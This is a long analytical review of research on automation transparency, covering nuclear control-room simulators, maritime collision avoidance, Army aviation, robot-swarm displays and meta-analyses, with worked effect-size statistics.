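Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report three experiments in which licensed crews ran a full-scope simulator, one that reproduces a whole nuclear power plant. The experiments are much older than the publication and appear to match studies from 2000, 2001 and 2009 that Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, list for the Halden Reactor Project, a research programme in Norway.

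The first two experiments concerned small automatic devices that act on individual parts of a plant. An interlock blocks an action that would be unsafe at that moment. A controller regulates a variable such as temperature or pressure. Limitations and protections keep readings within set bounds, and programs switch groups of components on or off in a fixed order. These devices can affect the plant without the crew realising it. For example, an operator who can't start a pump may not know that an interlock is blocking it.

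The transparent displays showed automatic activity next to the component it affected. Crews also had separate displays for following controllers and programs in detail, and verbal messages about what the automation was doing. According to van de Merwe and colleagues' review, crews with these displays responded faster to minor and major upsets, detected more deviations, and reached more of their goals, such as completing every step of a start-up sequence. They also rated their tasks as less complex.

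Awareness improved only in the second experiment, and only when the messages gave the cause of an equipment failure as well as what had failed. The measure was SART, the self-rating scale, so crews may have felt better informed without being so. Still, the result makes sense, because a crew can often see from the plant's readings that a pump has stopped, but the cause is harder to work out.

The first experiment may be weaker evidence than Skraaning and Jamieson's summary suggests. *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (Britt, Skjerve and colleagues, 2002) describes two Halden experiments that are probably the ones they summarize. Licensed operators dealt with two types of automation malfunction. One interface explicitly showed what the automatic system was doing, in graphics and words, and the other left operators to infer it. The first experiment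 found no clear effect on how well the operators and the automation performed together, though the researchers learned from it what to change in the interface. The second experiment found a clear effect.

If these are the same experiments, Skraaning and Jamieson found a benefit in the first one that the original researchers did not. Different measures could explain this, since a crew can respond sooner to an upset without leaving the plant in a better state. The overlap would also mean the researchers needed a second attempt to get a convincing result from the same general idea, even with professional users and a realistic simulator.

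### An agent that runs the whole plant

In the third experiment, automation took over much of the crew's work. It brought the plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power and did basic monitoring while everything was normal. The operators had to support the automation when systems failed.

With the plainer interface, crews had to work out the state of the plant from its readings. The transparent version added separate displays showing alerts, the agent's past, current and upcoming actions, and the part of the sequence it was carrying out. These displays brought no clear benefit, although most accounts of transparency recommend this kind of information. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that crews handled upsets no better, reached no more of their goals and had no better overview of the process, and that their workload did not change.

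Crews with the transparent displays also detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked system information less often. The missed deviations suggest that crews checked less because they had become less vigilant or were attending more to the agent and less to the plant, rather than because the displays had already given them what they needed.

Skraaning and Jamieson attribute the different results to the type of automation. They think transparency can compensate for the hidden influence of component-level devices, but they warn designers not to assume the same is true for agents.

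Jamieson and Skraaning's slides on the 2009 experiment suggest other reasons. The operators had never worked with automation that took active control of a whole plant, so they had to get used to the agent and its displays at the same time. The researchers also varied staffing, overview displays and scenario difficulty along with transparency, which makes an effect of transparency harder to isolate.

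The crews may also have needed the displays less than the researchers expected. According to the same slides, the researchers used performance data, video, interviews and experts' judgements to look for moments when operators had fallen "out of the loop", meaning that they had lost track of the plant and could no longer take over well. The researchers identified 17 probable cases, but after examining them concluded that performance had not dropped as expected. If the crews were already keeping track of the plant, displays meant to help them do so could improve little.

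### A hidden function in an airliner

*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) connects these findings to the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft had an automatic function, MCAS, that could push its nose down. Emails between the developers and the regulator show that the developers deliberately made MCAS work without pilots noticing it. This is "seeing-through" transparency, the opposite of what the displays in these experiments are meant to provide.

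Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, points out that the automation in the crashed aircraft worked as its designers had intended, but became uncontrollable when it received unreliable input. Trained professionals can fail to control even a limited automatic function when they can't see what it is doing. Without a comparison group, however, the accidents can't establish whether a better display would have prevented the crashes. Pilots also needed to know that the function existed and how to stop it, which is partly a matter of training.

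### Navigators reading a collision-avoidance system

*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, published by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues in 2024, reports an experiment in which ship's navigators had better situation awareness with transparent displays. The 34 navigators had to interpret the decisions and planned actions of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Such a system might one day steer a ship with nobody on board. Van de Merwe's *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* describes how operators at a remote station would supervise the ship and take over when necessary.

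The researchers chose what to show with unusual care, drawing on navigators' work as well as a general model of what agents should reveal. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, describes how they first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what people need to know to avoid a collision. Five navigators then took part in workshops to design the displays.

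The experiment used 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity. It compared four levels of transparency, which showed different amounts of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input. More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their workload.

In complex traffic, navigators were less aware of the situation, had a higher workload and took longer to understand the system, whichever display they had. With more transparency, however, they still understood the system's reasoning well. This matters because a supervisor is most likely to need help when several ships are manoeuvring at once.

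But navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display also showed its reasoning. The thesis says that transparency affected "task performance", which seems to refer to this longer time rather than to an improvement. A few more seconds could matter in a crowded harbour, though they may not on the open sea with a ship several miles away. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise care in time-critical applications.

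The navigators' job was to interpret the system, not to overrule it or steer the ship, so the experiment shows that professionals can understand an agent's reasons even in complicated traffic, but not that they would catch more of its mistakes. As with the squad-member robot, people are also likely to score better on questions about an agent's reasoning when the display shows that reasoning.

In a related study, *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) tested layers of information about how a collision-avoidance system reached its decisions. Participants preferred the layers that helped them predict what would happen next. However, the layers did not improve every level of awareness, and the researchers noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making. If supervisors follow a ship's plans more easily but question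 them less, better awareness might not make the ship safer.

### Army aviators and the workload panel

In November 2025, Vogl and colleagues reported what looks like the strongest evidence against transparency for professionals. Their 24 Army aviators averaged about 2,590 flight hours. According to the report's summary, a transparent display raised workload, an opaque display gave better comprehension and projection, and trust depended on how the automation took over tasks, not on the display.

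The transparent display had an extra panel that graphed the aviator's estimated workload over the past ten seconds and a forecast for the next five, with an upper and a lower threshold. When the estimate rose above the upper threshold, the automation either offered to take over a task or took it over automatically, depending on the session. When the estimate fell below the lower threshold, it offered to return a task or returned it automatically. Without the panel, the aviator saw only a row of switches, which turned red or green to suggest a change in the sessions where the automation made offers.

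The estimate came from workload scores that the researchers had given in advance to 192 modelled combinations of tasks, not from the aviator's body or behaviour. The panel therefore showed how demanding the current tasks should be for a typical person, which could be quite different from how busy a particular aviator felt.

The panel provided an unusual kind of transparency. It mostly showed aviators what the automation had registered about their own state, which belongs to the robot-of-human side of Lyons's model. It did not show in detail how the automation was performing the tasks it had taken over. The panel also let aviators adjust, to some extent, how the automation made its decisions, so one condition gave them both more information and more control than the other.

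### What the effect sizes mean

Vogl and colleagues report an effect of η² = .35 for the display's influence on workload. The symbol η² (eta squared) stands for the share of variation in the results that a difference between conditions accounts for. Because every aviator used both displays, the calculation leaves out the fact that some aviators always score higher than others. What remains is the average change between displays, set against how much that change varied from one aviator to the next. For two conditions and 24 people, the formula is

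η² = F / (F + 23)

F is the statistic from the significance test. For workload it was 12.52, and 12.52 / 35.52 is about .35. This corresponds to an average change of about 0.72 standard deviations of the aviators' individual changes. The effect is large, but the .35 doesn't mean that workload rose by 35%.

The value of η² also does not show the direction of an effect. It would be the same if the transparent display had lowered workload by the same amount, so readers have to look at the averages to see which display was better.

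| Average score | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning lights (of 100) | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio calls (of 100) | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| NASA-TLX workload (of 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

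(Higher is better except for workload. The first three rows undo the researchers' reversal of those scores.)

Only two of the ten workload measures, multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score, differed significantly between the displays. Both were better with the transparent display, if the researchers described the scoring correctly. Aviators' own workload ratings, given after each session and every 30 seconds during it, did not differ significantly, and neither did the measures of heart activity and pupil size.

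The contradiction most likely comes from a misread sign. The researchers combined the workload measures into a score that separated the two displays as well as possible, and the opaque sessions scored higher. Multitasking counted positively towards this score, so they concluded that aviators multitasked better with the opaque display. But they had already reversed the multitasking figures, so a higher value should mean worse multitasking. The opaque sessions also ranked higher on a separate score made from the awareness measures. Projection counted negatively towards that score, so a high score should go with poor projection, yet they again concluded that the opaque display was better. The printed averages may instead be wrong and the conclusions right. Until the researchers clear this up, the experiment is not good evidence that transparency raises workload.

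The finding about comprehension is more solid, since the text and the averages agree. Aviators understood less with the transparent panel, but mainly when the automation took tasks without asking. When they approved each handover, average comprehension differed by only 0.03 between the two displays. One comprehension question was about which tasks the automation had recently handled. The switches showed what was automated, while the panel's graph showed workload and may have drawn attention away from the answer.

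### Asking before taking over

Voluntary handover had clearer benefits than either display. It raised average comprehension from about 0.64 to 0.84, and the average radio score from 44 to 69. Comprehension probably rose partly because people more easily remember which tasks the automation has if they handed them over themselves. Remembering this is still useful to someone who may have to take a task back.

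The evidence on trust is weaker. The overall effect of handover on trust was large (η² = .34), but only one of the seven individual measures differed significantly. With voluntary handover, aviators looked less at the fuel task while the automation was running it, an average of about 13% compared with 26%. Questionnaire ratings of trust did not differ. Aviators who can choose may hand over tasks when they don't need to watch them, so less looking may partly reflect better timing rather than greater trust in the automation.

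### How realistic was the cockpit?

The participants were professional aviators, but the tasks they performed were much simpler than flying. In *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery*, Vogl, McCurry and colleagues (2024) describe the software as four simplified tasks like those in aviation. They see it as an advantage that non-pilots can easily learn the tasks, because this reduces the need to recruit experienced aviators.

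This is a serious drawback for the question of expertise. Thousands of flight hours may help an aviator divide attention or answer radio calls, but they give no special knowledge of when to switch on a simulated fuel pump. The simulation had no terrain, weather or mission, and aviators had only to score at least 60% on each task in training to take part in the main sessions. Vogl and colleagues acknowledge that the software lacks the complexity, stress and stakes of real missions, and they want tests in better simulators and real aircraft. Their advice to make opaque displays the default in demanding flight goes well beyond what four ten-minute sessions at a desktop computer can support.

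### Airline pilots and air traffic control

Two experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review come from civil aviation, but they add little to the case for transparency. One is the experiment in which airline pilots, acting as ground operators, checked a flight planner's recommended diversions. This was closer to their expertise than the fuel-pump task was to the Army aviators'. In the other, participants acted as air traffic controllers and accepted or rejected automated advice for keeping aircraft apart. According to the review, it isn't one of the four experiments with expert participants, so it can't show how working controllers would respond.

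The improvements in decision accuracy that van de Merwe and colleagues report for advice tasks come from tasks in which people chose among unmanned vehicles, not from these two experiments. McGuirl and Sarter's 2006 study of icing is better evidence about pilots and advice. Pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence followed wrong advice less often. This shows that professionals can use information about an aid's reliability in a particular case, but not whether they can use a full account of its reasoning.

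### What best explains the differences?

Lack of expertise can't explain why the third nuclear experiment failed, because licensed operators took part in all three. Inexperience with the particular agent is a more plausible explanation. The crews knew how to run a plant but not how to supervise an agent that ran it for them. Months of practice might have changed the result, but none of these experiments followed professionals long enough to test this.

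Time pressure doesn't explain the pattern very well either. The navigators needed longer to take in the system's reasoning, but the nuclear crews responded faster to upsets when they could see what component-level devices were doing. Extra information seems to slow people down when they have to read and interpret it, and to speed them up when it spares them a search for the cause of a problem. Either effect matters more under time pressure.

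Skraaning and Jamieson attribute their results to the type of agent. This explanation fits their three experiments, but it fits the navigators' results less well. A system that plans a ship's course through traffic is much more like the plant-wide agent than an interlock, yet seeing its reasoning improved the navigators' awareness. However, the navigators' awareness score measured how well they understood the agent, while the nuclear crews' score was about the plant. Perhaps the extra displays also helped the crews understand their agent, but led them to watch the plant less closely.

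The location of the information explains this possible trade-off most directly. A mark beside a valve tells an operator about the automation while the operator is already looking at the valve. A separate agent display requires the operator to look away from the plant, which could be why crews with these displays missed more deviations. But crews in the first two experiments had some separate displays as well, and several other things changed at the same time:

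| | First two nuclear experiments | Third nuclear experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Devices acting on individual components | An agent running the whole plant |
| Crew's main job | Operating the plant | Monitoring, and helping after failures |
| Extra information | Beside components, on separate displays and in messages | On separate displays |
| Familiarity | Ordinary plant devices | A new kind of automation |

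The Army experiment is also a reason not to attribute every problem to separate displays. Its panel was separate from the tasks, but aviators' warning-light scores were, if anything, slightly better with it.

Display location is therefore the best explanation for the missed deviations, but it is not established. To test it, researchers could give crews the same plant-wide agent and show its activities either beside the affected components or on a separate screen. If crews with the integrated display still missed more deviations than crews with no extra information, the problem would more likely lie in the agent or in supervising it.

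Such a test would also need failures that crews can't easily detect from the plant's readings alone. Skraaning's 2024 slides describe newer Halden experiments on such failures, in which automation masks a fault by continuing its normal control actions, or two automatic systems work against each other. These experiments test one operator at a time in a compact simulator, so they are less realistic than tests with a full crew. But the plant's readings alone might mislead an operator in these situations, and seeing what the automation is doing could help.

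## Does the form of the display matter as well as its content?

Form probably matters, but very few experiments have tested it separately from content. Content is the information a display gives the operator, and form is how the display presents it. Suppose an agent rejects a drone because the drone is low on fuel. The interface could give that reason as a written sentence, an icon beside the drone or a spoken message without changing the content. Adding the number of litres left would change the content.

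To test form alone, researchers need displays with equal content. As a rough check, someone with unlimited time should be able to answer the same questions from either display. If so, any difference in results must come from how easily people find and use the information. To test form and content together, researchers could compare four displays: a short and a long list of reasons, each as text and as icons. This would show whether icons help in general and whether a long list helps only when it is shown as icons.

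Most experimenters have changed form and content at the same time. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) describes how this happened between the Mercado experiment and the 2016 follow-up by Stowers and colleagues. In the first experiment, the plans had separate wheels of factors, one above the other, so students had to compare the plans factor by factor. In the follow-up, both plans appeared as circles on the same set of scales, and the higher circle marked the better plan for time, fuel or coverage. Hollow circles marked uncertain values, and yellow text at the same height gave the reason for the uncertainty.

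Cha and colleagues report that uncertainty information did little for performance in the first experiment but improved it in the second, and suggest that the new design was partly responsible. But nobody used the old design with the new information, so the experiments can't show whether it was. The difference between the two experiments is also doubtful, because according to Bhaskara's figures, uncertainty information had already helped students reject bad advice in the first.

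### Techniques for presenting information

Ecological interface design, which Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente developed from the late 1980s, aims to draw the limits and relations of a task so that people can see them without calculating. A 2014 display for supervising drones similarly shades the ground that each drone has covered or can still cover, and leaves the ground beyond its battery range blank. A yellow line is a warning that the drone can get to its next waypoint but not home again. An operator could work this out from the battery level and the distances, but would have to repeat the calculation for every drone.

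Cha and colleagues cite a 2007 petrochemical industry study in which people using an ecological display scored higher and diagnosed faults better than people using the existing display. This is good evidence for ecological design, but it doesn't isolate the effect of form, because ecological design guides both what a display shows and how it shows it.

Integrated displays bring together information that people need to combine. Designers can place the items close together, or link them with a shared colour, a line or a pattern. Examples include the shared scales in the Stowers follow-up and the marks beside plant components in the nuclear experiments.

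Some visual features, such as a bright patch on a heat map, attract attention before a person deliberately looks for them. Others can convey uncertainty without a number. In a 2002 experiment by Finger and Bisantz, people decided whether an icon stood for something hostile (a skull and crossbones) or friendly (a dove). Some saw icons that looked more degraded when the classification was less certain. Others saw the degraded icons with a probability, and others saw clear icons with a probability. According to Cha and colleagues, people who saw only the degraded icons did best. The experiment comes close to testing form alone, because the image and the number expressed the same uncertainty, though the number was more precise.

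Graphics can also replace text. In a 2012 air-navigation study, a box around an aircraft turned blue if the aircraft was running early and magenta if it was late. People did slightly better with this graphic than with the same kind of information in text.

Speech leaves the eyes free, but it doesn't remain available as text on a screen does. To compare the two, researchers would have to give some people an explanation aloud and others the same words in writing. Kox and colleagues' experiment with a talking robot doesn't allow this comparison because none of its participants read the explanation.

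### Where should the information go?

*Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2021) compared showing information at the centre of the view with showing it at the edge. Eighteen university students worked in pairs. Each pair shared nine real robots and had eight minutes to move six objects to a goal area, for up to eight points. The students gave orders on tablets, which showed the camera's view of the room with graphics drawn on top.

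Every pair played four games in random order, one with each version of the interface. In the central version, an arrow and a short label on each robot showed its heading and current task. The edge version had panels of icons for all the robots and objects, a blinking warning for faults, and a log of the partner's last three actions. A third version had both sets of information, and a fourth had neither.

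Patel, Sonar and Pinciroli (2021), in *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction*, then had 14 students do a similar task remotely, with simulated robots in a web browser. Both studies turned the results into rankings, with four points for each first place and one for each last place:

| Place of the information | Side by side: questionnaires (of 56) | Side by side: preference (of 72) | Remote: questionnaires (of 80) | Remote: preference (of 56) |
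|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 17.5 | 18 | 22 | 16 |
| Centre | 40 | 46 | 63.5 | 40 |
| Edge | 39 | 45 | 38 | 29 |
| Both | 43.5 | 72 | 76.5 | 55 |

(The questionnaire totals include only the scales on which the versions differed at least marginally, with p below 0.10.)

The preference totals imply that all 18 students in the first study ranked the version with both sets of information first and the version with no information last. Ten of them preferred the centre to the edge, and eight preferred the edge. The centre was clearly more popular in the remote study. Patel and colleagues suspect that students in the same room as the robots were too busy avoiding collisions to pay full attention to the screen.

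These rankings come entirely from self-reports. The students rated their own awareness (SART) and workload (NASA-TLX), their trust, and how well they understood the robots and their partner. The only objective measure, points scored, did not differ significantly between the versions in either study.

The versions may still have differed in usefulness. The samples were small and pairs improved with practice from game to game, which may have hidden a difference. Most pairs in the remote study also finished before time ran out, so a better interface could hardly have raised their scores.

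The bigger problem is that the central and edge versions also differed, as Patel and colleagues say, in the type and quantity of information they showed. The labels at the centre covered only the robots in view, while the panels at the edge summarised all of them. The version with both had the most information, so its popularity may have had nothing to do with placement.

The detailed ratings from the first study fit this explanation. Students felt they understood the robots best with the labels on the robots, but felt they understood their partner's intentions better with the edge panels, where they could see which object the partner had reserved. A fairer test of placement would show the same labels on the robots to some people and in a panel to others.

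The remote study also compared speech with the screen. Another 14 students worked with no communication, with a video call, with the interface alone, or with both. They rated talking above the interface for workload and for understanding their partner, but they found the robots easier to understand and predict with the interface. Again, the content differed, because partners who could talk could also ask questions and make plans. Points did not differ significantly here either.

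### One icon or 200 dots

*Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) compared displays for supervising very large groups of robots. Participants helped four groups of 200 simulated drones choose the best targets in a city. Drones that favoured a target recruited others until enough of the group supported it, much as honeybees choose a new nest. Participants could ask a group to investigate a target, abandon it or settle on it.

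One display showed all 800 drones as dots, coloured by what each was doing. The other showed a single icon for each group, with four sections that each grew brighter as more drones entered the state it represented. Both displays had pop-up windows with more detail about groups and targets. The two therefore differed less in content than the displays in the placement studies did, although only the first showed where each drone was.

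Twenty-eight people used each display. During the task, the researchers asked them questions with right answers, such as which groups were investigating a certain target or whether support for it would fall.

| Measure | Individual drones | One icon per group |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about what is happening now | 59% correct | 92% correct |
| Questions about what it means | 72% correct | 88% correct |
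| Questions about what will happen next | 65% correct | 90% correct |
| Average value of chosen targets (67 to 100) | 90.3 | 92.1 |

All three differences in awareness were significant, and people with the icons also rated their own awareness higher. The difference in the value of the chosen targets was not significant. Roundtree and colleagues conclude that the abstract display led to better performance overall, but much better awareness came with little or no improvement in the targets people chose.

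People found the icons more mentally demanding than the dots, even though average overall workload was slightly lower with the icons (57 out of 100, compared with 62). The researchers suggest that watching the dots move may have made a group's behaviour easier to follow, whereas people with the icons had to infer it.

The display may not explain all of the large gap in awareness. The two groups took part in separate evaluations, at Oregon State University and Vanderbilt University, with different software and screens. The printed scores also suggest that the groups did not answer the same mix of questions. For example, the lowest score in one group is 66.67%, which is impossible with five questions of one kind.

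The icons were not enough by themselves, either. People using them kept so many pop-up windows open that their screens were slightly more cluttered than the screens with 800 dots. One reason may be the use of brightness to show numbers. Cha and colleagues list 13 principles of display design, one of which is to use distinct colours instead of gradual changes. A brighter square shows that support is growing, but not whether it has passed the 30% a group needed before the operator could order a final choice. (A coloured outline did mark that point, but only around the target.)

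Earlier comparisons of individual and abstract displays had mixed results. Roundtree and colleagues cite one in which people were worse at guiding a group to or away from a place when they used an abstract display. In others they cite, people using an abstract display did as well or better at recognising the group's structure or coping with limited bandwidth. This makes sense if the best display depends on the decision. Someone steering a group around an obstacle needs to know where its members are, while someone choosing a target mainly needs to know how many members support it.

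### The US Army's 25% target

*Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2* (Perelman, Lakhmani and Wright, 2020) describes a US Army project to improve the interface from which crews would control robotic combat vehicles. The Army set a target for the project to show, by the end of the 2019 financial year, an improvement of at least 25% in a crew's understanding of a vehicle's actions, intentions, goals and general reasoning. "Intentions" meant the sequence of actions the vehicle would take to reach its goal, and "general reasoning" included the information and methods it used and their limits.

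The researchers planned four additions to the interface: a route planner combined with a display for comparing routes, a system of sound and touch cues, a way to convey the vehicle's surroundings through touch, and guides for keeping vehicles in formation.

In a second note under the same title, Perelman, Wright and colleagues (2020) tested the first addition with ten civilian employees of the Army's research laboratory. The existing interface drew a simple connection between a vehicle's position and its destination, so users could not tell whether the vehicle would drive through alleys or around the city. The new planner showed the whole route. Participants drew the route they expected the vehicle to take, and the researchers measured the area between the drawn and actual routes.

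The researchers report an improvement of 319%; by the published averages, the error fell by 83%. But the new display showed participants the answer, and the researchers acknowledge that any remaining error came from the drawing. The test confirms that the old interface lacked something crews would need. However, it tests content, and a percentage improvement is easy to achieve over a display that barely shows the route.

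In the second, harder test, participants saw a route on a map with threats marked and had to say what the vehicle had taken into account: ease of movement, electronic threats such as signal jammers, physical threats such as roadside bombs, or all of these. The new display showed a score for the route on each consideration. Participants improved by an average of 15.9%, well short of 25%, but nine of the ten did better with the display than without it.

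Even the 15.9% may be too high. Everyone judged 44 routes without the display and then the same 44 with it, so practice could explain part of the improvement. On the other hand, participants said the display's scale was hard to understand because it measured each route against the shortest one. The researchers later changed the scale. Comparing the old and new scales on the same routes would have tested form directly, but the researchers also added an overall score and let people see several routes at once.

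The project passed its target for predicting the vehicle's route but missed it for understanding the vehicle's goals and reasoning. Neither result fully tests the target, which was set for crews, because the participants were individual office staff at desktop computers. The U.S. Army's *Researchers improve human-AI interaction for combat vehicles* (2020) reports that active-duty soldiers later tested the software and that the more mature parts moved on to trials in vehicles. It gives no figure for how much the soldiers' understanding improved.

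The planned sound and touch cues address a different problem, which is that crews may miss new information. Perelman and colleagues expect this to happen if crews have to watch several screens for hours, and they cite experiments in which cues through a second sense improved performance and shortened response times. Roundtree and colleagues describe a reconnaissance experiment in which people working with a group of robots identified 99.9% of signals when colours and written messages came with speech and vibration. Such cues can affect whether people notice information in time, even if they add no content.

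### How much evidence is there on form alone?

There is only a little evidence about form, and most of it concerns how easily people read a display. Besides the experiments with degraded icons and coloured boxes, Perelman and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Behymer and colleagues in which people compared plans faster with a plot than with a chart or matrix. The Army's route-comparison display builds on that plot. These results are a good reason to prefer a clear graphic to a block of text when people have to find or compare something quickly.

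These studies are weaker evidence about trust or reliance, because participants only had to identify an icon, judge an arrival time or compare plans. Bartlett and McCarley's experiments with coloured dots came closer to testing reliance, and none of the numerical formats showed a benefit. But changing the format of a number is a small change, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from a better graphic.

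The studies that found larger differences also changed things other than the form of the display. Roundtree and colleagues' result is the most promising, because a 25-point gap in awareness is hard to dismiss. But researchers need to repeat the comparison, randomly assigning people from the same pool to the two displays and asking everyone the same questions.

The US Army was still funding research on these questions in 2025. Automotive Research Center's *Dynamic Allocation of Information Through Auditory, Visual and Haptic Interfaces* describes a project begun that year on using sound, sight and touch when crews work with AI. An earlier project at the University of Michigan-Dearborn, which ended in August 2025, produced a simulator for testing people who share two tasks with an AI assistant. According to Automotive Research Center's *Investigating Required Transparency Information and Display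 Features through an Empirical Study*, researchers can adjust the assistant's level of transparency, its style of communication and which of the user's senses it communicates through. They could give every participant the same information and change only how it is presented.

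## Why do reviews and meta-analyses disagree about the overall effect?

Researchers who have summarized these experiments have reached quite different conclusions. One review found mixed results and another found mostly promising ones. Two meta-analyses from 2023 each combined many studies into a statistical average. One found large benefits, and the other could not establish any average benefit for task performance. The conclusions differ partly because the reviewers included different experiments, and also because they compared different kinds of displays and counted different things as success.

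### Counting significant results

Bhaskara reviewed five studies in 2017, all from the previous two years and from overlapping teams. Showing an agent's reasons tended to improve performance, but adding more information sometimes seemed to make it worse. Only two results support this warning: the harm from showing a report's age in the convoy experiment, and the extra fuel participants used in the soldier experiment, which is weak evidence of harm.

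Results for trust were inconsistent. Trust was highest with uncertainty information in Mercado's experiment, but in the 2016 squad-member experiment, trust did not differ significantly between the display with uncertainty information and the plainer ones. Bhaskara labelled the third display in each series "high transparency", although that display added uncertainty in Mercado's experiment, a forecast in the squad-member experiment and the age of a report in the convoy experiment. Some of the inconsistency may therefore come from using one label for displays that added different information.

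Two more small reviews followed in 2020. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft examined five experiments and found emerging evidence that transparency makes people use automation more accurately. They also found possible evidence of better awareness and a possible increase in workload, seen in pupil size in one study. More transparency did not consistently improve performance. Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson (2020), in *A Review of Transparency (seeing-into) Models*, compared four models meant to guide researchers on what to disclose about automation, and when and how. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe a review, evidently this one, that also covered five experiments, two of which were in the other review. It concluded that the evidence for the models was incomplete or inconclusive. The two reviews therefore covered only eight different experiments.

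Reviews like these mostly record whether each experiment found a significant effect, which can make a consistent benefit look inconsistent. Suppose a display improves performance by the same modest amount in every setting, and each experiment has only an even chance of detecting the improvement, as the maintenance experiment with 24 students did. The chance that five such experiments all find a significant benefit is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A reviewer would almost certainly see a mix of successes and failures, and might attribute the difference to the tasks or displays when it was due to chance.

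Chance can't explain all of the results, because small experiments seldom produce a significant result in the wrong direction. The convoy result needs another explanation, as does the finding that nuclear crews missed more deviations when they used a plant-wide agent's displays.

### A wider search

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched more systematically. They found 1,714 records in three databases, removed 139 duplicates, and cut the rest to 59 by reading titles and abstracts. The first author read all 59 in full, and the other two independently checked 25 of them. They kept 17 that were peer-reviewed, concerned a safety-critical field, compared degrees of transparency, and reported on awareness, workload or performance.

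Some of the 17 papers gave full statistics and others almost none, so the reviewers couldn't calculate an average. They sorted the results by the operator's role instead. Transparency looked promising for people who responded to an agent's proposals and for people who supervised an agent and could step in, but the results were unclear for people who only monitored.

The favourable conclusion about proposals is less certain than it sounds. The improvements in accuracy came from three experiments on choosing unmanned vehicles, one of which appears to be the 2021 experiment with conflicting descriptions. Response times rose in one experiment, fell in two and did not change in another.

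For supervision, the good results came from two teams, one working with drones and the other with nuclear control rooms. The nuclear paper counts as one of the 17 but reports three experiments, and the third had worse results than the first two. The reviewers fairly describe their findings for this group as "moderately positive", but that description is based on very few independent tests, and a designer could easily take it for a stronger endorsement than it is.

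Only five of the 17 papers measured awareness, workload and performance together. In three of these, performance improved in some respect while awareness stayed the same or improved and workload stayed the same or fell. The three include the nuclear paper, with its third experiment excluded, and the helicopter study, with awareness judged by its SAGAT scores alone. This result is encouraging and is the review's best support for the hope that transparency can be a "free lunch", but it rests on only three papers.

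### Large average effects

Sargent, Walters and Wickens published a much larger synthesis in 2023. Rajabiyazdi gives its size as 81 studies. Short, whose thesis Wickens co-advised, reports the average effects of introducing transparency or increasing it, presumably in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Overall | Routine work | When the automation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
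| Dependence on the automation | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Errors | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

An effect of −0.99 is large. If errors follow a bell curve, it means the average person with the more transparent display makes fewer errors than about 84% of people with the less transparent one. For an effect of −0.44, the figure is about 67%.

The overall effect on errors (−0.99) mostly reflects routine work. If it is a weighted average of the effects during routine work (−1.02) and failures (−0.44), failures contributed only about 5% of the weight. On the same assumption, they contributed about a third of the weight for dependence. The −0.44 is therefore the relevant figure for whether transparency protects people from a faulty agent. It is still a worthwhile benefit, but less than half the size of the overall effect.

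The figures for failures are also hard to reconcile. Dependence here is much the same as reliance. People who depend more on failing automation should make more errors, yet errors fell. The averages may come from different sets of studies, because few experiments measure every outcome. Or some of the extra dependence may have come after the failure, when the automation was working again and it made sense to use it. The rise in trust is ambiguous for the same reason, since people may have forgiven an isolated mistake or trusted an agent while it was misleading them.

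Short also cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that explanations of AI decisions improve users' performance. This is weaker evidence for transparency if the people without explanations also had no AI advice, because the advice itself could have produced the benefit.

### From an average to a new system

The displays tested range from a wheel of factors to a message about a drone's altitude, so transparency is unlikely to have the same true effect in every experiment. A random-effects analysis assumes that the true effect varies from study to study, and estimates its average and standard deviation, written τ (tau). The simplest way to average experiments assumes instead that there is one true effect, and that results differ only because each experiment tested a limited number of people.

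This changes how much each experiment counts. Its weight is

weight = 1 / (v + τ²)

where v is the uncertainty in that experiment's own result, expressed as a variance. For an experiment that divides 60 people between two displays, v is about 0.07. For one with 600 people, it is about 0.007. If τ were zero, the larger experiment would count ten times as much. If τ is 0.40, it counts only about 1.4 times as much. A very large experiment gives a precise answer about one display in one task, but it is still only one sample from the range of displays and tasks.

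Suppose an analyst pools ten experiments of about 60 people each. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The average effect on performance is 0.40, with a standard error of 0.15, and τ is 0.40. The 95% confidence interval for the average is

0.40 ± 1.96 × 0.15, or about 0.11 to 0.69

The whole interval is above zero, so the analyst can report that transparency improves performance on average. But a designer is building one system, and its true effect may be well above or below the average. The prediction interval gives the range in which the true effect for a new, similar system is likely to fall. It has to include both the uncertainty about the average and the spread around it:

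0.40 ± 2.31 × √(0.40² + 0.15²), or about −0.59 to 1.39

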